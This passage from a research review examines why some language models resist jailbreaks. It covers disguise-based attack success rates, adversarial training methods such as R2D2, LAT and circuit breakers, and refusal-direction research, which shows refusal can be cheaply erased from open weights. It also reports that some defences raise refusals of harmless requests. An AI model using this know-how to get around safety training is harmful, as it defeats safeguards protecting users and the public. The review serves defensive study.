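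The number of turns in a conversation can matter too. In Meta's evaluation, the Falcon model did well on single requests but much worse in conversations with several turns. Meta's researchers thought Falcon's fine-tuning data might have lacked such conversations.

### Weak spots by phrasing

*TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much different disguises helped the same set of harmful requests succeed. GPT-4o mini scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table gives success rates in percent.

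| Disguise | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 19 | 1 |
| Inside computer code | 25 | 64 | 5 |
| Cipher | 31 | 55 | 8 |
| Less common language | 40 | 36 | 11 |
| Past tense | 39 | 19 | 8 |
| Persona | 48 | 34 | 5 |
| ReNeLLM | 42 | 27 | 9 |

Mistral and Qwen2.5 were almost equally safe against undisguised requests, but code was the most effective disguise against Qwen2.5, while personas were the most effective against Mistral. Putting a request in the past tense more than doubled the success rate on Mistral and made no difference on Qwen2.5. Safety data that covered some phrasings better than others would produce roughly this pattern. Ability also plays a part, because a model that reads code or ciphers poorly may fail to produce a harmful answer regardless of its training.

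Llama 3.1 resisted all six disguises in the table. A mixture of them succeeded 31% of the time, but it contained only disguised requests that had already worked on a version of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Experiments that change the data

The same researchers then varied the training data. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety tuning on sets of harmful requests paired with safe replies, generally 3,000 pairs per set. In the experiment on phrasing, each set contained the same underlying requests in different disguises. These are the success rates, in percent, on several collections of test prompts:

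| Disguises in the training data | HarmBench, plain | XSTest, past tense | AdvBench, personas | DAN jailbreaks | JailBreakV jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 19 | 41 | 44 | 49 | 45 |
| Past tense only | 8 | 12 | 49 | 30 | 28 |
| ReNeLLM only | 7 | 20 | 36 | 26 | 24 |
| Mixture of six | 2 | 3 | 9 | 20 | 19 |

Training on the past tense alone helped against past-tense requests but not against personas. The mixture did better on every test in the table, including past-tense requests. Its biggest advantage was against personas, one of its six disguises. On the two collections of existing jailbreaks, it was only 5 to 10 points ahead of the sets with a single disguise. Broader phrasing therefore helped most against disguises included in training, and less against others.

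The mixture also kept only disguised requests that had jailbroken a model. Wu and colleagues do not describe a similar selection for the single-disguise sets, so some of the mixture's benefit may have come from harder examples rather than greater variety.

Researchers tested topic breadth by training the model on safety data covering either two or all 14 types of harm. The requests in both sets were similar in length and had no added disguises. Both sets made the model safer overall. Compared with the broad set, the narrow set made the model somewhat safer on the two topics it covered and less safe on the others, so refusal spread to topics outside the training data, but incompletely.

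A third experiment reduced the variety of vocabulary in the data. The original undisguised set lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench from 19% to 13%. The rate was 20% with a version rewritten in simpler words and 18% with a selection of similar requests.

Some of Wu and colleagues' results complicate their conclusion that each kind of diversity improves safety. They also trained the model on two older datasets, AART and ATTAQ, whose requests are spread much less evenly over 100 types of harm than those in their own dataset. On HarmBench, the attack success rate was 2% after training on AART, 1% after ATTAQ and 13% after their own undisguised set. On another test, StrongReject, the rates were 10%, 7% and 14%. All three sets had 3,000 examples, with replies generated in the same way. An even spread of topics alone evidently doesn't predict which dataset works best, even on fixed prompts.

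The replies in a safety dataset may matter as much as the requests. Two of the older datasets came with their own replies, and models trained on them did worst against the mixture of six disguises, with attack success rates of 69% and 47%. For the four datasets to which the researchers added new replies, the rates ranged from 21% to 34%. After training on HH-RLHF, one of the two datasets that came with replies, the model complied with 46% of the persona-disguised AdvBench requests, slightly more than before any safety training.

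How much safety data helps also depends on the starting model. Training on WildBreak, a dataset of varied jailbreaks, reduced the success rate of the persona-disguised requests from 71% to 35% for Mistral 7B, but only from 75% to 71% for Gemma 7B.

### More examples and different pretraining data

To test the effect of the amount of safety data, Meta trained six versions of Llama 2 with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the safety examples and kept the helpfulness data the same. As the share rose, average safety scores improved and the worst replies gradually disappeared. The scores came from Meta's own safety reward model, which was trained on the same annotators' judgements and could miss the same problems they did. Meta did not report running an automated attack on the six versions, so the experiment does not show how much safety data a model needs to resist one.

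There is less evidence about filtering the pretraining data. Meta chose not to remove toxic text aggressively before pretraining Llama 2. A classifier flagged about 0.2% of a sample of the English documents as probably toxic. Meta's researchers observed, without giving figures, that models with less filtered pretraining data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe, perhaps because a model must recognize harmful content to refuse it. Baichuan 2's developers did filter their pretraining data, but their models differ from Llama 2 in too many other ways for a comparison to show the effect of filtering.

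### Whether breadth helps against optimized prompts

Wu and colleagues used fixed test prompts, so their results do not show how well the same models would resist an automated search for jailbreaks. Searches have given mixed results for two models trained on jailbreaks in ordinary language. SafeRL became easier to break with GCG, but Tulu 3's SFT checkpoint resisted a short GCG search fairly well. The two models differ in training method as well as data.

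Llama 2, whose safety data included many styles of attack prompt, adds a little evidence that varied phrasing in that data can help a model resist GCG. But LAA and AmpleGCG often broke Llama 2, so varied examples may make working attack prompts harder for GCG to find without making them rare.

Wu and colleagues have released their datasets, which makes a more direct test possible. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the undisguised requests and another on disguised versions of them, then run long GCG and PAIR searches against both. If the disguised examples helped only against PAIR, that would suggest the model had learned to recognize human-sounding pretexts. If they also helped against GCG, the variety of phrasing in the safety data would be a much stronger candidate explanation for why some model families resist optimized attacks.

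## Training against live attacks

In adversarial training, researchers attack the model while it trains, teach it to refuse the prompts that the attack finds, and attack it again. Other safety data can also include many attack prompts, but they are all written before training starts. Adversarial training offers the clearest test of whether training causes resistance, because researchers can compare a model trained this way with one that wasn't.

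### A fixed set of attack prompts

Collecting attack prompts once and training on them takes less computation than generating new attacks throughout training. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, using prompts that people had written to attack an earlier model. They paired these prompts with a stock refusal and mixed them into the data for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model built on Meta's first LLaMA, so that about a fifth of the training samples were harmful prompts. The last column shows AlpacaEval, a measure of answer quality on ordinary instructions.

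| Training | Plain harmful request succeeds (%) | With GCG text (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca data only | 95 | 96 | 48.5 |
| Alpaca data mixed with attack prompts | 94 | 96 | 45.0 |
| Finished Alpaca, then 500 steps on the mixture | 89 | 95 | 47.4 |

The training made almost no difference under attack. But it had barely taught the model to refuse plain requests, so GCG had hardly any refusal to overcome. The researchers tried a harsher version that also trained the model away from the harmful replies. The model collapsed into repeating single words, even when only 5% of the samples were harmful.

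The "purple" experiments by Kim and colleagues are better evidence of the problem with a fixed set of attack prompts. Their retrained models resisted the old attack text but failed against a new search. A model can do well on a fixed set by learning to recognize those particular prompts, but a live attacker searches for prompts the model has not yet learned to refuse.

Jain and colleagues knew this and used fixed prompts because live attacks required too much computation. A single gradient computation can be enough to attack an image classifier, but one GCG attack could take hours. They estimated the difference in computation at five to six orders of magnitude.

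### How R2D2 works

Mazeika and colleagues found a way to afford the live attack. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), appeared in the same paper as HarmBench. It keeps a pool of 180 test cases throughout the training. Each one consists of an attack prompt $x$ and the opening $t$ of a harmful reply that GCG is trying to obtain. Starting from the Mistral 7B base model, they repeated these steps 500 times:

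1. Draw eight test cases at random from the pool.
2. Improve their prompts with five steps of GCG against the current model, and keep the improved prompts in the pool.
3. Compute the losses on those eight prompts and on some ordinary conversations.
4. Update the model to reduce the total loss.

After every 50 updates, they reset a random 20% of the pool and GCG started again on those cases, which kept the prompts varied.

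R2D2 saves compute by reusing the pool. Running eight new GCG attacks for each of the 500 updates, at 20 minutes per prompt, would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours. The whole R2D2 run took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. But the attack is weaker at any given moment. An average test case gets only about 11 steps of GCG between one round of resets and the next, though it keeps its progress if it isn't reset.

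The total loss is the sum of three parts. Write $f_\theta(t \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to the harmful opening after the attack prompt, and $t_{\text{refusal}}$ for a fixed refusal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\left(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x)\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)$$

The away loss makes the harmful opening less likely, and the toward loss makes the refusal more likely. The third part is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations. Without it, the model could reduce the other two losses by refusing everything.

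Suppose GCG has found a prompt that gives the harmful opening a probability of 0.9. The away loss is then 2.30. When training lowers the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. It is 0.11 at a probability of 0.1 and 0.01 at a probability of 0.01, so lowering the probability further barely reduces the loss.

If the model gives the opening a probability of one in ten thousand after a plain request, the away loss is 0.0001 and the model learns practically nothing from it. Training with this loss therefore requires an attacker, here GCG, to supply prompts on which the loss is still large.

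### What R2D2 changed

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of HarmBench's text requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B, which had been the most resistant models until then. The closest thing to an untreated version is Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model and a similar training setup. These are the success rates in percent:

| Attack | Zephyr, self-contained | R2D2, self-contained | Zephyr, with supporting text | R2D2, with supporting text |
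|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 83.0 | 1.0 | 86.0 | 48.0 |
| GCG | 90.5 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 21.0 |
| Human-written templates | 83.4 | 5.2 | 88.7 | 36.2 |
| AutoDAN | 97.5 | 10.5 | 96.0 | 43.0 |
| PAIR | 70.0 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 67.0 |
| TAP | 83.0 | 76.5 | 91.0 | 78.0 |

Every attack's success rate fell. On self-contained requests, GCG's fell by 90 percentage points, but TAP's fell by only 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues noted that robustness improved least against attacks unlike GCG and suggested training against several kinds of attack at once.

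Similarity to GCG doesn't fully explain which attacks R2D2 resists, because it also resisted the human-written templates well, and those are in ordinary language. It may matter more that GCG and the templates leave the request in its original words, while PAIR and TAP reword it. But the success rate of a simpler attack, in which a language model writes new prompts without getting feedback on them, fell from 79.3% to 1.6%. Rewording therefore seems to defeat R2D2 mainly when the attacker can find out which rewordings work.

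The refusals also carried over poorly to requests with supporting text, where R2D2 complied almost half the time with no attack at all.

Zephyr is an imperfect control for R2D2. Zephyr had no safety training, whereas R2D2 both learned to refuse and was trained against a live attack. Zephyr also went through preference optimization, which R2D2 did not. Ordinary refusal training on the same requests might have produced some of the 90-point fall under GCG.

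How much this training reduces general ability is also uncertain. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, R2D2 got 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct got 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues considered general performance preserved. But Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, scored the same two models at 6.00 and 7.60, a gap about three times as large.

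### Attacking the numbers instead of the text

GCG is slow because text is discrete, so it has to swap tokens and test the results. Inside the model, however, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding, and an attacker who can alter those numbers directly can follow the gradient instead.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) describe a training method called CAT in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. CAT takes ten gradient steps to shift the embeddings of a harmful request so that a harmful reply becomes more likely, with a limit on how far each embedding can move. It then trains the model to refuse anyway. Each attack used about 128 times less computation than one in R2D2, and the whole training used 299 times less.

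Training against shifted embeddings made five models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters substantially more resistant to the text attacks GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, and in the best cases no attack succeeded. This result was not obvious in advance, because shifted embeddings usually don't correspond to any actual text. The tests used only 40 requests, though, and an attack with a true success rate of 7% would fail on all 40 about one time in twenty.

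Xhonneux and colleagues also tried R2D2's away loss and could not get a model that was both robust and useful. They used $\log f_\theta(t \mid x)$ instead, which has the opposite problem, because training could keep reducing it forever. It falls as much when the probability drops from 1% to 0.1% as from 10% to 1%, so they had to add a cut-off. They found that R2D2 itself often refused harmless requests.

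A later paper, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), proposes an explanation for why training on shifted embeddings also protects against text attacks. For a simplified transformer, it derives a bound on the error under such attacks, and this bound shrinks as the embedding shifts used in training get larger. Real chat models are far more complicated, so the explanation may not hold for them.

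Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack deeper into the model. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations, the numbers that pass between layers. The reasoning is that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so training there might reach whatever produces the harmful behaviour instead of covering it up. Let $f_\theta$ be the layers before the perturbation and $g_\theta$ the layers after it. For a harmful request $x$ with a refusal $y$ and a harmful reply $\tilde{y}$, the attacker looks for

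$$\delta^\star = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\left(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\ \tilde{y}\right)$$

and the training then adjusts $\theta$ to make $\mathcal{L}\left(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^\star),\ y\right)$ small. In other words, the attacker pushes the activations toward the harmful reply and the model learns to refuse despite the push. In practice the researchers perturbed four layers at once.

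Their experiment on Llama 3 8B includes the control that R2D2 lacked, a copy of the model given the refusal training without perturbations. In this table, success rates are in percent, and prefilling means the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
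| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |

For GCG, refusal training without any attacker accounts for about 16 of the 19 points, which makes it more likely that some of R2D2's gain also came from plain refusal training. For PAIR, refusal training alone made the model somewhat worse, but the perturbations more than offset this.

These differences may be unreliable because the researchers estimated that, in some cases, most of the successes their judge counted were false. They also perturbed embeddings and activations together, so the experiment does not show how much perturbing the activations added.

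Compared with refusal training alone, LAT took about nine times the computation and left the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 2.6 points lower. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B with LAT and with R2D2. LAT did as well or better on all but one measure and used about a thirty-sixth of the GPU-hours. When the researchers attacked their Llama 3 model by hand, they still found jailbreaks that worked, including one with an innocent-sounding pretext.

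### Circuit breakers

The circuit breaker method does not use an attacker during training. Zou, Phan and colleagues reasoned that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write harmful content, whatever the prompt. If training disrupts those states, developers don't have to anticipate which prompts attackers will use.

The method compares the model's activations before training, $h_{\text{old}}$, with the activations of the model in training, $h_{\text{new}}$. On harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between them, with negative values counted as zero:

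$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h_{\text{old}} \cdot h_{\text{new}}}{\|h_{\text{old}}\|\,\|h_{\text{new}}\|}\right)$$

On ordinary text, a second loss keeps the activations where they were:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \|h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}}\|$$

At the start, the two sets of activations are identical, so the rerouting loss is 1. It reaches zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, and by then the model can no longer continue the harmful text coherently. All the weight is on the rerouting loss at first, then gradually shifts to the other loss until both count equally.

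If a model already refuses well, a harmful request puts it into a refusing state, so the harmful states needed for training never appear. The researchers got around this by including harmful replies in the training data without the requests that would have prompted them.

They compared the result with R2D2 on HarmBench's requests. Both defended models are from the Mistral 7B line. Success rates are percentages, and the average covers ten test conditions, including plain requests.

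| Attack | Mistral 7B Instruct | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| TAP prompts found on another model | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |

R2D2 was slightly ahead on GCG, the attack it had trained against, and far behind on most of the others. The prefilling result is probably the best evidence of what R2D2 learned. Its away and toward losses concern only how a reply begins, and when the attacker wrote the beginning, the model continued the harmful reply nearly half the time. Circuit breakers act on the content that follows, and the model trained with them continued 4.9% of the time.

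The training lowered MT-Bench scores only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama 3 8B. The average success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B dropped from 38.1% to 3.8%, but refusals of harmless requests increased. The protection also depended on the topics in the training data. When the researchers trained separate models on single categories of harm, each model was most resistant in its own category, and training on broad categories protected better against other harms than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime.

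The most impressive of these results did not hold against a stronger version of the embedding attack. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) raised the attack's success rate from 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3 to 100% on both. They were suspicious of the earlier results because, in other fields, an attack that can change a model's inputs without limit always succeeds.

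The embedding attack's success shows that the original test was too weak to support a claim of resistance to such attacks, which are a realistic threat for an open-weight model. It doesn't show that text attacks would do as well, or that circuit breakers are worse than other training, since the attack also succeeded 100% of the time on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and an ordinary Mistral model.

### Attacks unlike those in training

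Much of the work since then has tried to train against a wider range of attacks without using as much compute as R2D2. *MixAT* (2025) combines text attacks with embedding attacks, roughly as Mazeika and colleagues had recommended. MixAT takes about as long to run as CAT, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026). *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) aims to reduce compute further by restricting how much of the model can change.

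*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* cites a 2025 theoretical result by Fu and colleagues that training against added text of one length protects against added text that is quadratically longer. If this holds, training can use short attacks, which take less compute to generate. But the result is about longer versions of the same attack, and R2D2 did poorly against attacks of a different kind.

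Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that an adversarially trained model may refuse an elaborate optimized prompt and then answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. They argue that training can fall short by failing to find the worst perturbation of a given request or by starting from too few requests. Earlier methods worked hard on finding the worst perturbation but started from small fixed datasets. CAT, for instance, looks for the worst small shift around each training request, but a past-tense version is a different request and may lie well outside the area it searches.

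Their remedy is to generate many more starting points. An ordinary language model predicts a reply from a prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in text in any position, so it can also start from a harmful reply and suggest prompts that would naturally lead to it. The researchers generated 1,000 candidate prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 most effective, and applied CAT to the resulting 1,600 prompts. They report substantially better robustness on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B than with earlier methods, including LAT, MixAT and circuit breakers.

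They also prove a limit on what the generated prompts can miss. Let $R_{\text{true}}$ be the model's average worst-case loss on real harmful prompts and $R_{\text{gen}}$ the same average on generated ones. If the loss never exceeds $M$ in size and the two distributions of prompts differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average (in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1), then

$$\left|R_{\text{true}} - R_{\text{gen}}\right| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

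With $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two averages could differ by at most 1. But nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for real attack prompts. This method's loss also uses log-probabilities, which have no maximum size, so the bound is of little use for judging a particular trained model.

The tests also partly overlap with the training. One of the attacks uses the same diffusion technique that produced the training prompts, so the results for GCG and PAIR are better evidence of protection against new attacks. Even in those results, some of the topics may have appeared in training, because the researchers trained on HarmBench behaviours and tested on JailbreakBench, which took some of its requests from HarmBench.

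Robustness carries over to unseen attacks, but unevenly. Training on shifted embeddings helped against text that was not used in training, and R2D2 resisted hand-written templates it had not been trained on. Protection was weakest against attackers who could reword the request and learn from the replies. None of these experiments shows a model that stays robust against a new attack designed specifically for it.

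### Whether released models had this training

Among the widely used models in HarmBench, Llama 2 comes closest to this kind of training. Mazeika and colleagues describe it as adversarially trained because Meta put it through rounds of manual attacks and retraining. These attacks were live in that the attackers responded to the current model, but the attackers were people rather than a program running as part of the training.

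If those rounds are why GCG has trouble with Llama 2, protection must have carried over from human-written prompts to optimized gibberish. With R2D2, protection carried over only partly in the other direction, from optimized gibberish to human-written prompts.

The descriptions of the other open-weight families in HarmBench mention no automated attack running during training. The developers of Tulu 3 and K2, who disclose much more, used ready-made collections of adversarial prompts. The public evidence does not settle whether training against live attacks explains the resistance of newer models. Qwen3.5 resists nearly all of PAIR's attempts, which could be the result of training against live attacks that reword requests, but also of a large and varied fixed dataset or reinforcement learning with a safety reward.

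## How refusal works inside the model

Developers rarely publish enough about training to show what makes a model resistant, but anyone can run an open-weight model and examine its activations. A resistant model could differ internally from a vulnerable one in at least two ways. Attack text might weaken its refusal signal less, or its refusals might depend less on how a reply begins. Researchers have evidence on both, but most of it comes from comparing prompts within one model, not from comparing models.

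### The refusal direction

At each layer, a token's activation marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just before the reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

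$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} a(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} a(t)$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $B$ is the set of harmless ones, and $a(t)$ is the activation for instruction $t$ at one layer and token position. The researchers computed a candidate for every layer and position and kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

The projection $a \cdot \hat{r}$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, measures how strongly a request activates this direction. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with a harmful average of (5, 4) and a harmless average of (1, 1). Then $r$ is (4, 3) and $\hat{r}$ is (0.8, 0.6). The harmful average has a projection of 6.4 and the harmless average has a projection of 1.4. A new request at (4, 5) has a projection of 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2, so the model would probably refuse it. If added text moved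 the activation to (1, 2), the projection would fall to 2.0, close to the harmless average.

When Arditi and colleagues erased this direction from the activations, all 13 models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including a question about the health benefits of yoga, so the direction controls refusal. Permanently removing it from a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing, so someone who has the weights doesn't need to search for a jailbreak.

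In the same experiment, removing the direction with no system prompt gave attack success rates on HarmBench requests of 79.9% for Llama 2 7B, from a resistant family, and 74.8% for Qwen 7B, from a vulnerable one. With each model's default system prompt, the rates were 22.6% for Llama 2 and 79.2% for Qwen. Llama 2 evidently has no backup mechanism that keeps it refusing once the direction is gone, unless it has a system prompt. Its resistance to GCG more likely comes from how hard it is for a prompt to suppress the direction.

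### How attack text suppresses refusal

Arditi and colleagues examined this suppression in one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, using a single suffix (text added after a request) that worked as a jailbreak. They ran each of 128 harmful requests unchanged, with that suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The requests activated the refusal direction strongly both when unchanged and with random suffixes. The successful suffix reduced the activation to about the level of harmless requests.

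They then looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. Attention heads are the parts of the model that move information between tokens. When the prompt had no suffix or a random one, these heads drew mainly on the harmful request. When it had the successful suffix, they drew on that instead and contributed much less to refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) argues that attacks exploit the concentration of safety in a few heads, and reports that spreading safety over more heads makes models more robust.

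A result from one suffix on one model cannot explain why Qwen is easier to attack than Llama 2. Park and colleagues found that projections onto a refusal direction also tracked LAA's success across a few system prompts, but this comparison, too, was within individual Llama 2 models.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied suppression on a much larger scale. They used GCG to produce 100 suffixes for each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests on Qwen2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Llama 3 70B judged the replies, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of 2,000 replies.

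For each combination, they measured how strongly the plain request activated refusal, how far the suffix pushed the activation away from refusal, and how far it moved the activation sideways, at right angles to the refusal direction. In the two-dimensional example, the plain request's projection onto the refusal direction is 6.2, the push is 4.2 and the sideways shift is 0.6.

The researchers used logistic regression to predict which combinations would succeed. The table shows how much the log-odds of success change when a measure rises by one standard deviation. "Alone" means the regression used only that measure, and "joint" means it used all three and their interactions. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

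| Measure | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Push away from refusal, joint | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Plain request's refusal activation, alone | 0.31* | −1.54 | 0.08* | 0.07* |
| Plain request's refusal activation, joint | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* |
| Sideways shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
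| Sideways shift, joint | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained by the joint measures | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

The push predicted success in all four models. In the joint regression, one extra standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 for Qwen2.5 and 2.9 for Llama 3.2. That would raise a combination's chance of success from 1% to about 18% in Qwen2.5 and 3% in Llama 3.2.

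The plain request's refusal activation was a less consistent predictor. On its own, it predicted success only for Vicuna, where requests differed most in how strongly they activated refusal. In the joint regression, it predicted success for every model except Llama 3.2. This would make sense if success depends on how much refusal activation remains after the suffix is added. For a given push from the suffix, a request that starts with higher activation also ends with higher activation. But requests that start higher may also drop further, which could hide the effect when the regression doesn't include the push.

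Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variance in whether a suffix found for one worked on the other.

These regressions predict which suffixes will break a given model. They do not predict which models are hard to break, because Ball and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each model and rescaled the measures to have a mean of zero. If every suffix had pushed Llama 2 half as far as Qwen2.5, the rescaling would have hidden it. A comparison between models would need a common scale, such as the share of the distance between the harmful and harmless averages that a suffix removes. (In the two-dimensional example, it removes 4.2 out of 5, or 84%.)

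The measures also explained least for Llama 3.2, the model on which suffixes carried over least often. Either its resistance depends on something else, or there were too few successes to reveal a pattern. The same problem arose when suffixes were moved between models. Hardly any suffixes found on Qwen2.5 worked on Llama 3.2, and no measure was significant. For suffixes moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5, the push again predicted success.

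Two experiments tested whether changing these quantities changes the outcome, and the effects were small. When the researchers reworded requests, the versions that activated refusal more were slightly harder to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 for Qwen2.5 and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. They also altered GCG on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push, testing six strengths of this preference. The best strength raised the average success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, while the two highest lowered it below the original rate. The much stronger correlation within each model may therefore arise partly because successful suffixes tend to produce a large push, even when something else makes them succeed.

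### More than one direction

A model might be harder to attack if its refusals drew on several independent directions, because a suffix would have to suppress all of them. There is good evidence that refusal involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions from different sets of prompts, which included harmful requests, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees).

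Adding almost any of the directions made the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, from a moral objection to a terse statement of confusion. Removing them gave less uniform results. The table shows the percentage of previously refused prompts that each model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
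|---|---|---|---|
| From one general set of harmful requests | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| From requests for help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| From a mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The low figures in the first row do not refute Arditi and colleagues, because many of the test prompts were ones a model should decline for reasons other than harm. The paper's text also describes a much larger effect on safety refusals than this row suggests. A single direction computed from varied prompts still removed most refusals. Joad and colleagues conclude that different refusals share a common core but also have features specific to a topic or style.

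According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models have distinct directions for recognizing harm and for refusing, and that a model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed its refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. None of these results shows that models with more refusal directions resist more prompt attacks.

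Labunets comes closest to testing the idea by changing how many directions refusal uses. The measure is stable rank, which for a matrix $M$ of activation differences with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ is

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

This measure equals 1 if all the differences lie along one direction and 4 if they spread evenly over four. For refusals in OLMo 2 1B, the measure was between about 1 and 3. Labunets attributes this concentration to the repetitive openings of training refusals, which push the activations the same way each time.

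To test this explanation, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening words, and compared the copies once each refused about 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction eliminated fewer of their refusals. This was a controlled intervention, but the attack edited activations directly, and no one has tested whether varied openings also help against GCG or PAIR.

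Labunets also compared OLMo 2's released checkpoints. Removing the refusal direction had a much smaller effect after SFT than after DPO or RLVR. Similarly, Tulu 3's SFT checkpoint was the hardest to jailbreak. However, the direction and the stable rank changed little between OLMo 2's checkpoints, so they do not explain why the removal had a larger effect on the later ones.

### Shallow safety alignment

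The other main account of refusal concerns the model's reply instead of the user's request. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety tuning mainly changes the first few tokens a model writes. On 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of Llama 2 7B's replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and 96.7% of Gemma 7B's began with "I am unable".

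To measure how deep the change goes, the researchers compared each chat model with its base model on written-out harmful answers. At each position $k$ in an answer $y$ to request $x$, they computed the KL divergence between the models' predictions for the next token:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

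The sum runs over every possible next token $v$, and $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that point. $D_k$ is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that doesn't. If the chat model gives the refusal token a probability of 99% and the base model gives it 5%, the divergence is about 2.9. If the probabilities are 60% and 55%, it is about 0.005.

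For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence between the chat and base models was large over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller afterwards, so the chat model continued the answer much as the base model would.

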